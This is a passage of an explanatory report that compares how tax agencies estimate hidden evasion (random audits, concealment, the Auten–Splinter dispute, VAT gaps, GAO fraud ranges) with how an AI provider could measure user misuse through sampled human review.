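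Concealment costs everyone the same amount, so the cost becomes trivial for a rich enough taxpayer. The benefit remains significant relative to her income, as long as the share she wants to hide doesn't shrink towards zero as she gets richer. Above some level of income, she will therefore always buy concealment.

A simpler version with numbers shows how audits come into this. Ignore her attitude to risk and suppose that the amount of tax she hides, T, is fixed. Concealment is worth its cost if:

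κ < chance of an audit × (detection rate without concealment − detection rate with it) × (1 + f) × T

Again, f is the fine as a share of the evaded tax. Suppose the fine equals the evaded tax, so f = 1, and concealment costs $50,000 and reduces the chance that an audit detects the evasion from 80% to 10%.

| Chance of an audit | Hidden tax above which concealment pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | $3.6 million |
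| 5% | $710,000 |
| 17% | $210,000 |

The last row uses the rate of operational audits for the top 0.01%. If the agency audits almost nobody, few people need to pay for concealment. If it audits often but always in the same way, many more people gain by paying for it. More frequent audits also discourage some people from evading at all, so the agency should not necessarily audit less. But as it audits more, it should expect a growing share of the remaining evasion to be the kind its audits miss.

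A random audit can then make the group that evades more appear to evade less. Suppose people with middle incomes hide 10% of their income and examiners find half of the hidden amount, while the rich hide 16% and examiners find a twentieth of the hidden amount. The audits will show that people with middle incomes hide 5% of their income and the rich hide 0.8%.

The model explains why the observed pattern could arise, but the researchers did not estimate the cost of concealment or test how people respond when audit rates change. The audit records are much stronger evidence that examiners missed evasion than that frequent audits caused people to hide it better.

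### How much was missing

Random audits can't say how much they missed, so Guyton and colleagues added estimates of offshore and business evasion under three sets of assumptions.

| | Random audits alone | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American wealth in tax havens in 2007 | – | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Taxable return on that wealth | – | 4.65% | 6% | 11% |
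| Share of partnership and S corporation business income unreported | – | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Share of the top 1%'s true income unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

These figures leave out detection-controlled estimation, a correction that adds back some missed income, but not what even the best examiners miss, such as most offshore accounts. The correction alone raises the unreported share of income for the top 1% to 12.4%. Also including the new adjustments brings the share to between 14.1% and 21.8%, with a benchmark of 17.1%.

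The adjustments raise the estimate of total unreported income by only 11% to 29% over the standard IRS method. An agency that wanted just the total could tolerate an error of that size, but the error would matter much more to an agency deciding whom to audit, because the missing income is concentrated in a very small group.

The assumption about offshore wealth has since passed a rough test. Since 2014, foreign banks have had to report Americans' accounts to the IRS. Researchers used these reports to estimate that Americans held about $2 trillion in tax havens between 2015 and 2018. The 2007 benchmark would have reached about that level by 2016 if it had grown by 8% a year. The assumption about partnerships has no comparable support.

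In an earlier version of the paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2023) said that accounting for hidden methods raised the estimated unreported income of the top 1% by half. By December 2025, they gave a wide range of estimates instead, partly because of a dispute about how to allocate the income that examiners miss.

### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

In May 2021, the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticised the first version of the paper, arguing that its estimates for the top 1% had an "inherent upward bias". According to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021), the two economists did not dispute that random audits miss a lot of offshore and business evasion.

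Auten and Splinter objected mainly to the correction for missed income. The first version multiplied whatever an examiner found by a fixed factor, about 3.4 for most unreported income. But an examiner who found a lot of unreported income was probably thorough and missed little. Tripling that amount could mistakenly place the taxpayer among the highest earners. Auten and Splinter instead used factors that ranged from 8 for people with very little detected evasion to 1 for those with the most.

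Reck and colleagues replied that the error could go in either direction. Suppose 10% of examiners find everything and the other 90% find only a fifth. Together they find 28%, so the average factor for scaling up what they find is 3.6. The right factor is 1 for people whose examiner found everything and 5 for everyone else. A fixed factor therefore ranks some people too high but many more too low.

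They then applied factors that vary, like Auten and Splinter's, in two ways. Applying them to each person's total income reduced estimated evasion in the top 1%. Applying them separately to each type of income, which is closer to how the IRS makes its correction, mostly left the estimate about the same or raised it.

Auten and Splinter also thought that 15% was a better guess than 20% for unreported business income. Reck and colleagues reanalysed the S corporation audits and got 19%, which differs from an earlier IRS figure because that figure used a different denominator. Reck and colleagues seem to be right, at least for S corporations, since their 19% doesn't include any unreported income that the examiners missed.

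Auten and Splinter had found a real weakness in the correction. Guyton and colleagues later wrote that the criticism "rightly identifies an important gap" in understanding of the method. The December 2025 version drops the fixed factor and spreads the correction across income groups under three explicit assumptions. The choice among them changes the unreported share for the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points, so the paper no longer gives a precise estimate of how much the very rich evade. Its conclusion that random audits missed certain evasion methods doesn't depend on that choice.

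The argument is also part of a larger dispute about inequality. According to Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality*, Auten and Splinter find a lower income share for the top 1% than Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman do in every year from 1960 to 2019. Equitable Growth helped to fund the evasion study, so it is not neutral. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, call unreported income the largest source of disagreement.

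Auten and Splinter defend their method in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). They say that it fits many years of audit data, and that the rival method assigns more hidden income to someone who starts reporting more honestly, which they call "backwards". The second point is a fair objection to assigning hidden income to individuals in proportion to what they report, but a good fit to audit data is weak support for an estimate of income that audits can't detect. Auten and Splinter attribute about 18% of unreported income to the top 1%, whereas Guyton and colleagues get between 21.9% and 39.4% when they include all their adjustments.

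An AI provider could easily repeat the mistake of using one factor for everyone. Suppose its reviewers find 900 accounts that send spam and 10 that belong to professional hackers, and the provider believes the reviewers catch half of all violators. It would double both numbers and get 1,800 and 20. If the reviewers actually catch 53% of spammers and 5% of hackers, the true numbers are about 1,700 and 200. The provider's total would be off by less than 5%, but its estimate for hackers would be a tenth of the true number.

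### What concealment does to an estimate

Suppose 1% of an AI service's users are violators. Reviewers detect 80% of those who act openly and 10% of those who conceal what they are doing, and they never accuse an innocent user. If v is the true prevalence and c is the share of violators who conceal, then:

measured prevalence = v × [(1 − c) × 80% + c × 10%]

When 20% of violators conceal, a random sample will show a prevalence of 1% × (64% + 2%) = 0.66%. When 60% conceal, it will show 1% × (32% + 6%) = 0.38%. Measured misuse falls by 42% even though the number of violators is the same.

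The checks described earlier don't solve this. Suppose the provider measures its detection rate with planted cases, all of which are open violations because its staff don't know how the concealers work. It will measure a rate of 80% and divide its findings by that. Having two reviewers read every case and estimating the total from the overlap between their findings doesn't solve the problem either.

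| Share of violators who conceal | True prevalence | Measured | Corrected with planted cases | Corrected with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.66% | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 40% | 1% | 0.52% | 0.65% | 0.70% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.38% | 0.48% | 0.55% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.42% |

Both corrections bring the estimate closer to the truth, but both still show a steep fall that never happened. Because the two corrected estimates roughly agree, the provider might conclude that the fall was real, and a larger sample would only make the provider more confident in that error.

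Concealment can also hide an increase in misuse. If the true prevalence rose from 1% to 1.74% while the share of violators who conceal their misuse rose from 20% to 60%, measured prevalence would stay at 0.66%.

The provider could correct the estimate if it knew how many violators conceal their misuse and how often it catches those who do, but it knows least about these people. A random sample still sets a lower limit on the share of users who are violators, which is 0.38% in this example. But the provider can't treat a fall in that number as a fall in misuse unless it has other evidence that concealment hasn't increased.

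### Adaptation by AI users

The best-documented example at an AI company involves distillation, or model copying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic considers this a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

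These figures average nearly 700 exchanges per account, which is not extraordinary for a heavy user. Anthropic described networks that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced banned ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers.

The 24,000 accounts all worked for three companies. A random sample of 1% of accounts would have included about 240 of them. The provider would have to link these accounts to count the operations correctly, as with the fake investment firm that spread its work over 20 accounts.

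Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to a better product, not to monitoring, but the switch shows how fast an organised user can change what it does.

Some users also divide their work among providers, so each company may see only harmless-looking parts of it. In an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI described operations that used more than one company's AI. Sharing findings between companies helps, and Anthropic said industry partners had seen some of the same copiers on their own platforms.

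None of this shows what share of violators hide their misuse, since the companies can describe only the users they caught. The people who copy models on this scale have money and engineers, while someone who writes fake reviews may never think about monitoring. Going by the model above, concealment should be most common where users would lose the most from a ban, so a provider should probably assume a different share for each policy category.

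### Changing the examination unpredictably

A violator who knows which method reviewers use can prepare for it. Preparing is harder if the provider chooses at random among several methods.

Suppose the provider also has a team that checks payment records and links between accounts instead of the wording of conversations. This team finds 60% of violators, however carefully they phrase their requests. The provider sends half of its randomly chosen accounts to the reviewers who read conversations and half to this team. On average, the two groups will detect 70% of violators who act openly and 35% of those who disguise their wording. Disguise now lowers a violator's chance of detection by 35 percentage points instead of 70, so it is half as valuable.

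Using two methods also helps with measurement, because the provider can distinguish better concealment from less misuse, as long as violators haven't also learned to hide their payments and links. If the share of violators who disguise their wording rises from 20% to 60%, the readers' figure will fall from 0.66% to 0.38%, a 42% drop, but the other team's figure will stay at 0.60%. A real 42% drop in misuse would lower both figures by 42%. The provider would need to examine about 16,000 accounts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.38% and 0.60%.

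Varying the method makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next, as HMRC found when it improved its audits of small companies. A provider can reduce this problem by examining part of each sample the same way every time and changing the methods only for the rest.

No new method will work for ever. Guyton and colleagues note that more sophisticated audits may encourage even more sophisticated concealment, if any is available. The provider therefore needs to keep developing methods and shouldn't reveal which ones it is currently using. It can still publish their results and past detection rates. Some violators will respond by leaving the monitored service, which no method of examination can measure.

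### Re-examining old records

The offshore crackdown let researchers go back to old random audits and see what the examiners had missed. An AI provider could plan for this kind of review by storing each random sample with its sampling weights. When it later discovers a new method of concealment, perhaps through a tip from a bank or another provider, it can reread the old samples to look for it.

Suppose a sample of 50,000 accounts contains 500 violators, 60% of whom conceal their misuse. Reviewers would find 160 of the 200 open violators and 30 of the 300 concealers, and so measure a prevalence of 0.38%. A year later, the provider discovers a concealment method that half of the concealers had used. If a new review finds 120 of those 150 people, compared with 15 in the first review, the total rises from 190 to 295 and the estimate from 0.38% to 0.59%.

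The second review also gives a detection rate for that method, based on real cases instead of planted ones. The first reviewers found 15 of the 120 cases now known, or 12.5%. The true rate was 15 of 150, or 10%, because the second review missed 30 cases.

To correct its estimate, the provider should search the stored random sample, even if it also searches all its other records for offenders. New cases from the whole service would show that the method exists and might lead to bans, but only the sample has known inclusion probabilities. The corrected estimate would still be too low, because it leaves out misuse by methods nobody has discovered yet.

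Re-examination can also create a false trend. By 2026, the provider may have had two years to discover the methods that people used in 2024, but only a few months to discover the new ones. If it revises all its past estimates and plots them on one chart, the older years will look worse because it knows more about them, and misuse will always seem to have fallen recently.

The solution is to compare estimates of the same age. The provider could publish a first estimate for each year, revise it twelve and twenty-four months later, and compare first estimates only with first estimates. This comparison still assumes that the provider discovers new methods at a steady pace. If it hires a much better team of investigators, the revisions will grow even if violators get no better at hiding.

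## Activity that no audit sample covers

Re-examining filed tax returns does not reveal people who never filed. Tax agencies have two main ways to estimate what those people owe. They can compare outside records with the list of filed returns to see who is missing, or they can estimate the tax the whole economy should have produced and subtract what they received.

### People who never file

For tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated the nonfiling gap at $39 billion a year, or 8% of the gross tax gap. GAO splits this into $32 billion of individual income tax and $7 billion of employment tax.

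Suppose a tax agency has forms from employers and banks covering ten million people, and 9.4 million of them filed returns on time. Of the 600,000 who didn't, 400,000 earned too little to have to file. The other 200,000 should have filed and, going by the forms, owed an average of $8,000. Their employers had already withheld $6,000 per person and sent it to the agency. The nonfiling gap counts only the tax still unpaid, so a nonfiler whose employer withheld the full amount adds nothing to it. Here the gap is 200,000 × $2,000, or $400 million.

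The forms report income but not the deductions a person could have claimed, so the agency must make assumptions about them. A bigger problem is that matching finds only people who appear in someone else's records. A roofer who takes only cash and never files is missing from both lists. If she also did one job for a company that reported paying her $5,000, the agency will find her but may think she earned only $5,000.

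The IRS's estate tax estimate has a similar limitation. GAO notes that the estimate covers returns people filed late but not returns they never filed.

The IRS excludes illegal income from the tax gap for a different reason. The government aims to stop the illegal activity, and stopping it would also eliminate the tax due. That is a reasonable position for a tax agency, but an AI provider couldn't use the same argument, because criminal uses are among those it most needs to count.

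The shadow economy also includes legal work that people hide from the government, and random audits cover only some of it. If the roofer files a return and leaves out her cash jobs, an auditor might find them. TIGTA once recommended that the IRS develop a way to estimate the tax gap for the informal economy and study whether it could do the same for offshore evasion, according to Tax Notes' *TIGTA Recommends IRS Revamp Its Tax Gap Calculations*.

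### The VAT gap

Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on most goods and services, and it suits the second approach well. Shops have a reason to hide their sales from the tax agency, but their customers have much less reason to hide what they spent from a government statistician. If households spent £60 billion on restaurant meals, and the price included VAT at 20%, restaurants should have charged £10 billion of VAT. Adding up such figures for the whole economy gives the theoretical liability, and the rest is subtraction:

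VAT gap = theoretical VAT liability − VAT received

VATupdate's *Preliminary estimate of the VAT gap (tax year 2024 to 2025)* reports HMRC's first estimates for 2024–25: a theoretical UK VAT liability of £182.1 billion and a gap of £11.4 billion, or 6.2%. This implies that HMRC received about £170.7 billion after adjusting for the timing of payments.

About 70% of the theoretical VAT liability comes from household spending. The other 30% comes from housing, government, charities and businesses that can't reclaim the VAT they pay, according to HMRC's *Second estimate of the VAT gap*. HMRC used forecasts for that 30% because it didn't yet have final data.

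The gap is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one changes it a lot. If HMRC had overestimated the theoretical liability by 1%, the true gap would have been £9.6 billion instead of £11.4 billion. VATupdate (2026) reports that HMRC had raised its estimate to £11.9 billion, or 6.5%, by March 2026.

The estimated gap was £13.1 billion in 2022–23 and £8.9 billion in 2023–24. British traders are unlikely to have become that much more honest in a year and then less honest again. Changes in the economy and the timing of payments explain some of the movement.

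HMRC combines top-down estimates like this with random audits and other methods to estimate the gap for all taxes. It also revises this estimate after publication. HMRC first put the 2023–24 gap at 5.3% of the tax due, then raised it to 6% a year later. According to ICAEW (2026), the accountants' professional body, HMRC said that tax gaps are "best used as a long-term indicator of compliance".

Unlike an audit sample of filed returns, a top-down estimate can include a trader who has never registered for VAT, as long as the spending data include her customers' purchases. But the method can't identify her, her industry or how she avoided the tax, and the gap it measures also includes honest mistakes. If buyer and seller both hide a sale, it may be missing from the spending data as well as the tax records. Hidden sales are also missing from both if statisticians estimate spending from traders'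 own tax returns.

The method works well for comparing places and long periods. The Brussels Times' *EU faces €200b tax black hole as Commission urges united reforms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission put the EU's VAT gap at about €125 billion a year. The Commission's previous report put it at €128 billion for 2023. That was 9.5% of the theoretical liability, up from 7.9% in 2022, according to Meridian Global Services' *VAT Gap in Europe 2025*. Finland and Austria had gaps below 5%, while Romania and Malta had gaps above 20%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Uncollected VAT in Europe Amounts to €128 Billion, Report Finds* (2025). Differences that large are hard to attribute to errors in national statistics.

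Portugal's VAT gap was about 4% in 2023, which The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Lets About 900 Million Euros of VAT Slip Away* (2026) credits to electronic invoicing and invoice codes. Portugal has no estimate of the gap for personal or corporate income tax. That gap is much harder to calculate because each taxpayer's income tax depends on allowances, deductions and rates that consumption data don't show.

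### GAO's estimate of tax fraud

In September 2026, GAO estimated that the US government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion in tax to fraud each year. Neither audits nor national accounts measure this loss directly. The range combines three simulations using data from 2018 to 2024. Each simulation uses a different kind of evidence and requires the analyst to make an important assumption.

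| Component | What it covers | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| IRS cases | Fraud that courts have confirmed, and suspected fraud that the IRS detected | How much of the suspected fraud was really fraud |
| The tax gap | Detected and undetected potential fraud within the gap | How much of the gap is deliberate |
| The shadow economy | Tax evaded on activity that people hide from the government | How large the activity is, and how much tax was due on it |

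The second question is especially difficult because, as GAO itself has pointed out, the IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes. *The IRS Lost $304 Billion to Fraud* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the IRS complained that GAO had blurred the two. GAO replied that its estimate excludes taxpayer error and that its definition of fraud matches the IRS's. GAO's definition is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the people who understated their income did so deliberately.

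GAO handled this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst chooses a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. A computer draws a value at random from each range, calculates the total loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals gives the final range.

Here is a much simpler version with invented numbers. Suppose the tax gap is $500 billion and 10% to 40% of it is fraud, or $50 billion to $200 billion. Fraud in the shadow economy outside the tax gap adds $20 billion to $80 billion. The computer treats every value in each range as equally likely.

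| Assumptions | Range containing 90% of the totals |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% of the gap is fraud, and the two quantities are unrelated | $100 billion to $250 billion |
| 20% to 30% of the gap is fraud, and the two quantities are unrelated | $137 billion to $213 billion |
| 10% to 40% of the gap is fraud, and both quantities are high or low together | $81 billion to $270 billion |

The second range is half as wide as the first only because the analyst made a bolder assumption, without learning anything new. Running the simulation more times wouldn't narrow any of these ranges, whereas auditing more returns reduces the margin of error of a random audit.

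The example also assumes that the two sources don't overlap. A builder's undeclared cash jobs belong to the shadow economy, but the tax gap may already include them. Adding the two without removing the overlap would count that lost tax twice.

The top of GAO's range is 2.6 times the bottom. The estimate is precise enough to show that the IRS catches only a small part of the fraud, but it would be unlikely to show a 25% rise in fraud from one year to the next.

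The width of such a range can reflect real changes during the period as well as uncertainty about any single year. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated that fraud cost the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year between 2018 and 2022, a range that contained 90% of its simulated losses. Concord Coalition's *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* points out that these years included both normal times and the pandemic, when the government was quickly handing out trillions of dollars.

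*GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill* (GovIntegrity, 2026) adds the two estimates to get $349 billion to $825 billion. Adding both low ends and both high ends gives too wide a range unless the errors in the two estimates move together. More usefully, GovIntegrity cautions against reading too much into the $88 billion of invalid and potentially fraudulent refunds that the IRS says it prevented from 2018 to 2024. That figure is the value of the refunds the IRS blocked, some of which may not have been fraudulent.

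### AI use outside the sample

A random sample of one company's conversations leaves out AI use anywhere else. The missing activity falls into three groups, some harder to include than others.

- Some people run models on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer never sees the requests. It can't ban anyone, and users can remove any safeguards that come with the download.
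- Some services keep no records. They delete conversations immediately, or agree not to store the requests of certain business customers. A classifier can still check requests as they arrive, and the provider can keep a running count of flags. But reviewers can't go back to a random sample later to find what the classifier missed.
- Some providers store conversations but don't sample them for misuse, or won't share the results. This gap is the easiest to close, because a sampling frame exists. A new law or a change of management could make the conversations available for audit.

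Each group's share of AI use is hard to measure, for much the same reason that its misuse is hard to measure. Nobody receives a report when someone runs a model on a laptop. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a million customers of a company's app while another sits unused on a student's hard drive. A company that routes developers' requests to many different models can count how often they choose open-weight ones. But its customers aren't typical of all users, and its counts leave out people who run models on their own machines.

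Matching doesn't help much either. A cloud company knows who rented its computers, but usually not what they asked a model to do, and a computer shop knows even less.

Even a reliable figure for the share of use outside the sample wouldn't be enough. Suppose monitored services have a misuse rate of exactly 0.1%, measured without error. The overall rate then depends on two more numbers:

| Share of users elsewhere | Overall rate if 0.1% of them are misusers | If 1% are | If 5% are |
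|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.59% |
| 20% | 0.10% | 0.28% | 1.08% |
| 40% | 0.10% | 0.46% | 2.06% |

Higher rates of misuse on unmonitored services are plausible because people with something to hide have a reason to choose them. But many others choose these services because they handle medical records, distrust large companies or enjoy tinkering with software. Assuming that unmonitored users are mostly criminals could be as wrong as assuming that they are like everyone else. A larger sample from monitored services couldn't be used to measure misuse on unmonitored ones, because it would still contain none of their activity.

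An estimate for all AI use would also need a common list of harmful uses, because providers' policies differ and apply only to their own customers. Someone who writes scam letters with a model on his own computer may be committing a crime, but he isn't breaking the rules of a service he doesn't use. Tax law, by contrast, applies to the roofer whether or not she files a return.

### Evidence from the harm itself

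If nobody can sample the use of AI, an analyst can look for the harm it causes. Banks record fraud losses, security companies collect malware, victims complain, and police seize computers. This evidence is useful because it can include harm from any model, wherever the offender ran it.

Fraud losses most resemble tax gap figures because they are measured in money. But many victims never report their losses, often out of embarrassment. If a bank starts refunding victims, more of them will report, and recorded fraud will rise even if actual fraud does not. Few victims can also say whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them.

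The espionage group described earlier had AI agents rewrite its malware until security products no longer detected it. One operation can therefore add many different samples to a malware collection, while the version that worked best may never enter it. An analyst may suspect from the code that a model wrote it, but this is hard to confirm because models learned to program from human code and programmers also copy code from models.

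Seized chat logs are better evidence because they may show what the offender asked for and which model answered. They could even help estimate how much misuse a provider's sample leaves out. Suppose police examine 200 computers from fraud cases and find that 80 of the suspects had used AI to commit the fraud, 50 with a particular monitored service and 30 only with other models. The monitored service covers 50 of the 80, or 62.5%. If its own audits suggest that it has 5,000 fraudsters, the total would be about 8,000:

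total misusers = misusers on the monitored service ÷ share of all misusers who use that service

The two most likely errors both make the estimated total too low. A model that stores no conversations may leave nothing on the computer for police to find. If some cases began with a tip from the monitored service, its users will be overrepresented among the people caught. If the true coverage were 25%, the total would be 20,000. Police could avoid the second error by leaving out cases that began with a provider's tip, but they would still be studying only people they had caught.

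None of these sources supplies a fixed total like the theoretical liability for VAT. Statisticians can estimate what households spent on restaurant meals, and the law sets the tax due on them, but nobody knows how much fraud to expect in a country with a given amount of AI. An analyst might estimate total AI computing from chip sales and subtract what the monitored services use. That would give a rough idea of how much computing happens elsewhere, but not of how much misuse, because there is no known rate of misuse per hour of computing.

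To get from harm to AI's part in it, the analyst needs a longer calculation:

harm due to AI = total harm × share involving AI × share of that harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise

Suppose a gang defrauds 1,000 pensioners, 600 of them with letters written by a model. The gang used to write its own letters, and 500 of the 600 would have fallen for those too. AI was involved in 60% of the frauds but responsible for only 10%. The first figure describes how criminals use AI, and the second measures how much worse AI has made fraud. The first can come from chat logs, but the second requires knowing what the gang would have done without the model, which the gang itself might not know.

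The harm due to AI can also be greater than one would estimate from the number of letters. A model may let the same gang write to ten times as many people, or to people whose language the gang doesn't speak. Nearly all of the extra victims are then due to AI, even if each letter is no better than the old ones.

Recorded harm is a poor measure of attempted misuse. If someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon and fails, there are no victims to count. Outcome data may contain no sign of the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse for years, even while an attempt is under way.

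### When misuse falls on one service and rises overall

Suppose reviewers at one monitored service audit its users without missing any misuse or accusing anyone wrongly, and find that the misuse rate has halved in a year. For simplicity, assume that nobody uses more than one service.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the monitored service | 10 million | 12 million |
| Misusers on the monitored service | 100,000 | 60,000 |
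| Misuse rate on the monitored service | 1% | 0.5% |
| Misusers elsewhere | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| All misusers | 150,000 | 200,000 |

The total number of misusers has risen by a third. Some of the change may be displacement. If all 40,000 of the missing misusers moved to other services or downloaded a model, they account for almost half of the increase elsewhere, and the other 50,000 are people who started misusing AI without ever using the monitored service. The two million extra users also lowered the monitored service's misuse rate a little, since with ten million users it would have been 0.6%.

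Unlike concealment, this problem leaves a service's own figure correct, but the figure covers only the people who still use the service. The company could truthfully say that misuse of its product has fallen, and its safeguards may be the reason, but a newspaper would be wrong to report that AI misuse overall had fallen.

This mistake could happen even if every provider published an accurate rate. A strict service might have nine million users, 1% of them misusers, while a lax one has a million users, 10% of them misusers. A year later, the rates have fallen to 0.8% and 9%, but the strict service has six million users and the lax one has four million. Both companies can report progress, although the total number of misusers has risen from 190,000 to 408,000. To notice the increase, someone would have to collect each company's user count and rate, then add up the misusers.

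Outcome data can give some warning of AI misuse that can't be counted directly. Suppose banks trace scams to the AI accounts that helped produce them. If scams traced to the monitored service fall by half from one year to the next while the total number of AI-assisted scams that banks identify stays the same, fraudsters have probably moved to other systems, or new fraudsters have started using those systems. The comparison works only if banks recognise AI-assisted scams equally well in both years. They may well get worse at it, because a scam run with a model on the fraudster's own computer leaves no account to trace.

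## What a random review programme at an AI service would need

A company could measure misuse only on the services it runs. For example, an AI service that handles 100 million conversations a week might want to know how many of them help someone run a scam. This example covers only one kind of misuse to keep the arithmetic short.

### Estimating one week's scams

The provider employs ten fraud experts, who together can work about 5,000 hours each quarter. At $100 an hour, they cost $2 million a year. Each quarter they measure misuse in one week, which an outside statistician picks at random and reveals only after it ends.

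A cheap classifier has already scanned every conversation from that week and flagged 200,000 as possible scams. The statistician draws 2,000 of these (1 in 100) and 20,000 of the 99.8 million unflagged conversations (1 in 4,990). An expert reads each sampled conversation alongside the history of the account and any linked accounts, then decides whether the conversation was part of a scam. Reviews use all 5,000 hours, averaging half an hour for a flagged conversation and 12 minutes for an unflagged one, because most users in the unflagged group are obviously doing something else.

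Suppose the experts find 600 scams in the flagged sample and 8 in the unflagged one:

estimated scam conversations = (600 × 100) + (8 × 4,990) = 60,000 + 39,920 ≈ 100,000

About 0.1% of the week's conversations were therefore part of a scam, and the classifier flagged about 60% of those.

The 60,000 is accurate to within about 4,000, but the 40,000 is much less certain. The number of rare cases in a random sample follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 8 is consistent with a true average from about 3.5 to 15.8. Multiplying by 4,990 gives between 17,000 and 79,000 missed scams. Once the provider includes the uncertainty about the flagged conversations, the 95% range for the total is 77,000 to 139,000.

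| Scams found in the unflagged sample | Estimated total | 95% range | Share the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80,000 | 65,000 to 111,000 | 75% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 77,000 to 139,000 | 60% |
| 12 | 120,000 | 91,000 to 165,000 | 50% |

Four more finds would add 400 to the estimate if they came from the flagged sample, but 20,000 if they came from the unflagged one. Even if scammers' behaviour never changed and the count averaged 8, the experts would find 4 or fewer, or 12 or more, in about one measurement out of five. If the number of missed scams doubled from one quarter to the next, the provider would have less than a 40% chance of seeing a statistically significant rise. Comparing full years instead would raise that chance to about 90%. The provider could do somewhat better by sampling more heavily from conversations that the classifier almost flagged, as long as every other conversation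 kept a reasonable chance of selection.

Expert mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample. If the experts wrongly called one innocent conversation in 10,000 a scam, they would add two false finds to that sample and 10,000 scams to the estimate. A second expert should therefore recheck all eight finds, which takes a few hours. The experts will also miss some scams. If they recognised 160 of 200 cases planted by colleagues, and caught real scams at the same rate, the provider would divide its estimate by 0.8 and report 125,000 scams, with a range at least as wide as 96,000 to 174,000.

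These figures count conversations. To estimate the number of accounts, the provider should count each scam conversation it finds as 1/n of an account, where n is the number of scam conversations that account had in the week. Otherwise an account with 50 scam conversations would count 50 times as much as an account with one.

### What the provider can't find out

The experts will not be able to decide every case. A tax examiner who is unsure can ask for more evidence, and usually has better ways of getting it than these experts do.

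| | Tax examiner | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Has their return, but must work out what they really earned | Has the full text of the conversation |
| Who the person is | Usually has a name and tax number | Often has only an email address and perhaps a payment card |
| Why they did it | Seldom needs to know to calculate the tax | Often needs to know to decide whether it was misuse |
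| What they did next | Can demand records and check with banks or employers | Rarely sees whether anyone sent the letter or ran the program |
| What happens if they don't answer | Can usually disallow a deduction they won't document | Can close the account, but still doesn't know whether it was misuse |

The provider does have one advantage over a tax agency. A plumber can leave a cash job off his tax return, but a user has to show the model what a letter is about to get help with it. Even so, a harmless letter may be part of a criminal plan that the user doesn't mention.

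Suppose that, besides the eight clear scams, the unflagged sample contains 12 conversations that the experts can't classify. In one, a user asked for a warm message to a widower she had met online, and the account's history doesn't show whether she later asked him for money. The estimate of missed scams stays at 40,000 if all 12 are innocent but rises to 100,000 if all 12 are scams, before allowing for sampling error.

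The provider could write to the 12 users and ask what they were doing. Suppose five give convincing answers, one turns out to be a scammer and six never reply. There are now nine clear scams and six doubtful cases, so the estimate is between 45,000 and 75,000, a range half as wide as before. Because the letters would alert any scammers among the 12, the provider should first save whatever records it needs and check for complaints from banks.

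Identity checks on every user would be a much bigger step. They would make it easier to link accounts and harder for banned users to return. They would also shut out people without suitable documents, discourage users with good reasons to stay anonymous, and create a store of passport scans that hackers could steal. Professional criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to open the account. Even when the name is real, reviewers still wouldn't know from it what the letter to the widower was for.

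Checking everyone's identity would also make the results harder to interpret. If estimated scams fell from 100,000 to 60,000 after the checks began, many of the scammers might have moved to a service without checks. For measurement alone, it makes more sense to ask for identification only in doubtful sampled cases, and perhaps from customers who want to send very large numbers of requests.

### Reading innocent people's conversations

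About 21,400 of the 22,000 conversations the experts examine each quarter have nothing to do with scams. The experts also look at account histories, so while checking a request for a cover letter, they may see the user's questions about a divorce or a lump in her breast.

A user who has ten unflagged conversations a week has about a 1 in 125 chance that the programme will draw at least one of them over a year. The IRS planned to include about one return in 2,600 in its research sample for 2001. The AI programme would examine a larger share of people, but without the paperwork that made random tax audits so unpopular. Most AI users would never know that anyone had reviewed their conversations.

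That secrecy is convenient for users and the provider, but it leaves users with no way to correct an expert who misreads their conversation. Taxpayers, by contrast, know when they are being audited, and can explain an odd entry or appeal. At a minimum, the provider should tell all users that the programme exists, publish how many conversations human reviewers read, and let users reply before it bans them over an ambiguous sampled case.

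The provider can also show reviewers less of each history. Reviewers can't read a long history in twelve minutes, so a language model could pick out the passages about money, identities and payments, and remove names. But the model might leave out the passage that would have exposed a scam. To test for this, experts could read some histories in full. Most of these should come from the flagged sample, where 30% of cases are scams. Five hundred histories from the unflagged sample would most likely contain no scams, so experts would learn almost nothing from them about how often the model leaves out the evidence.

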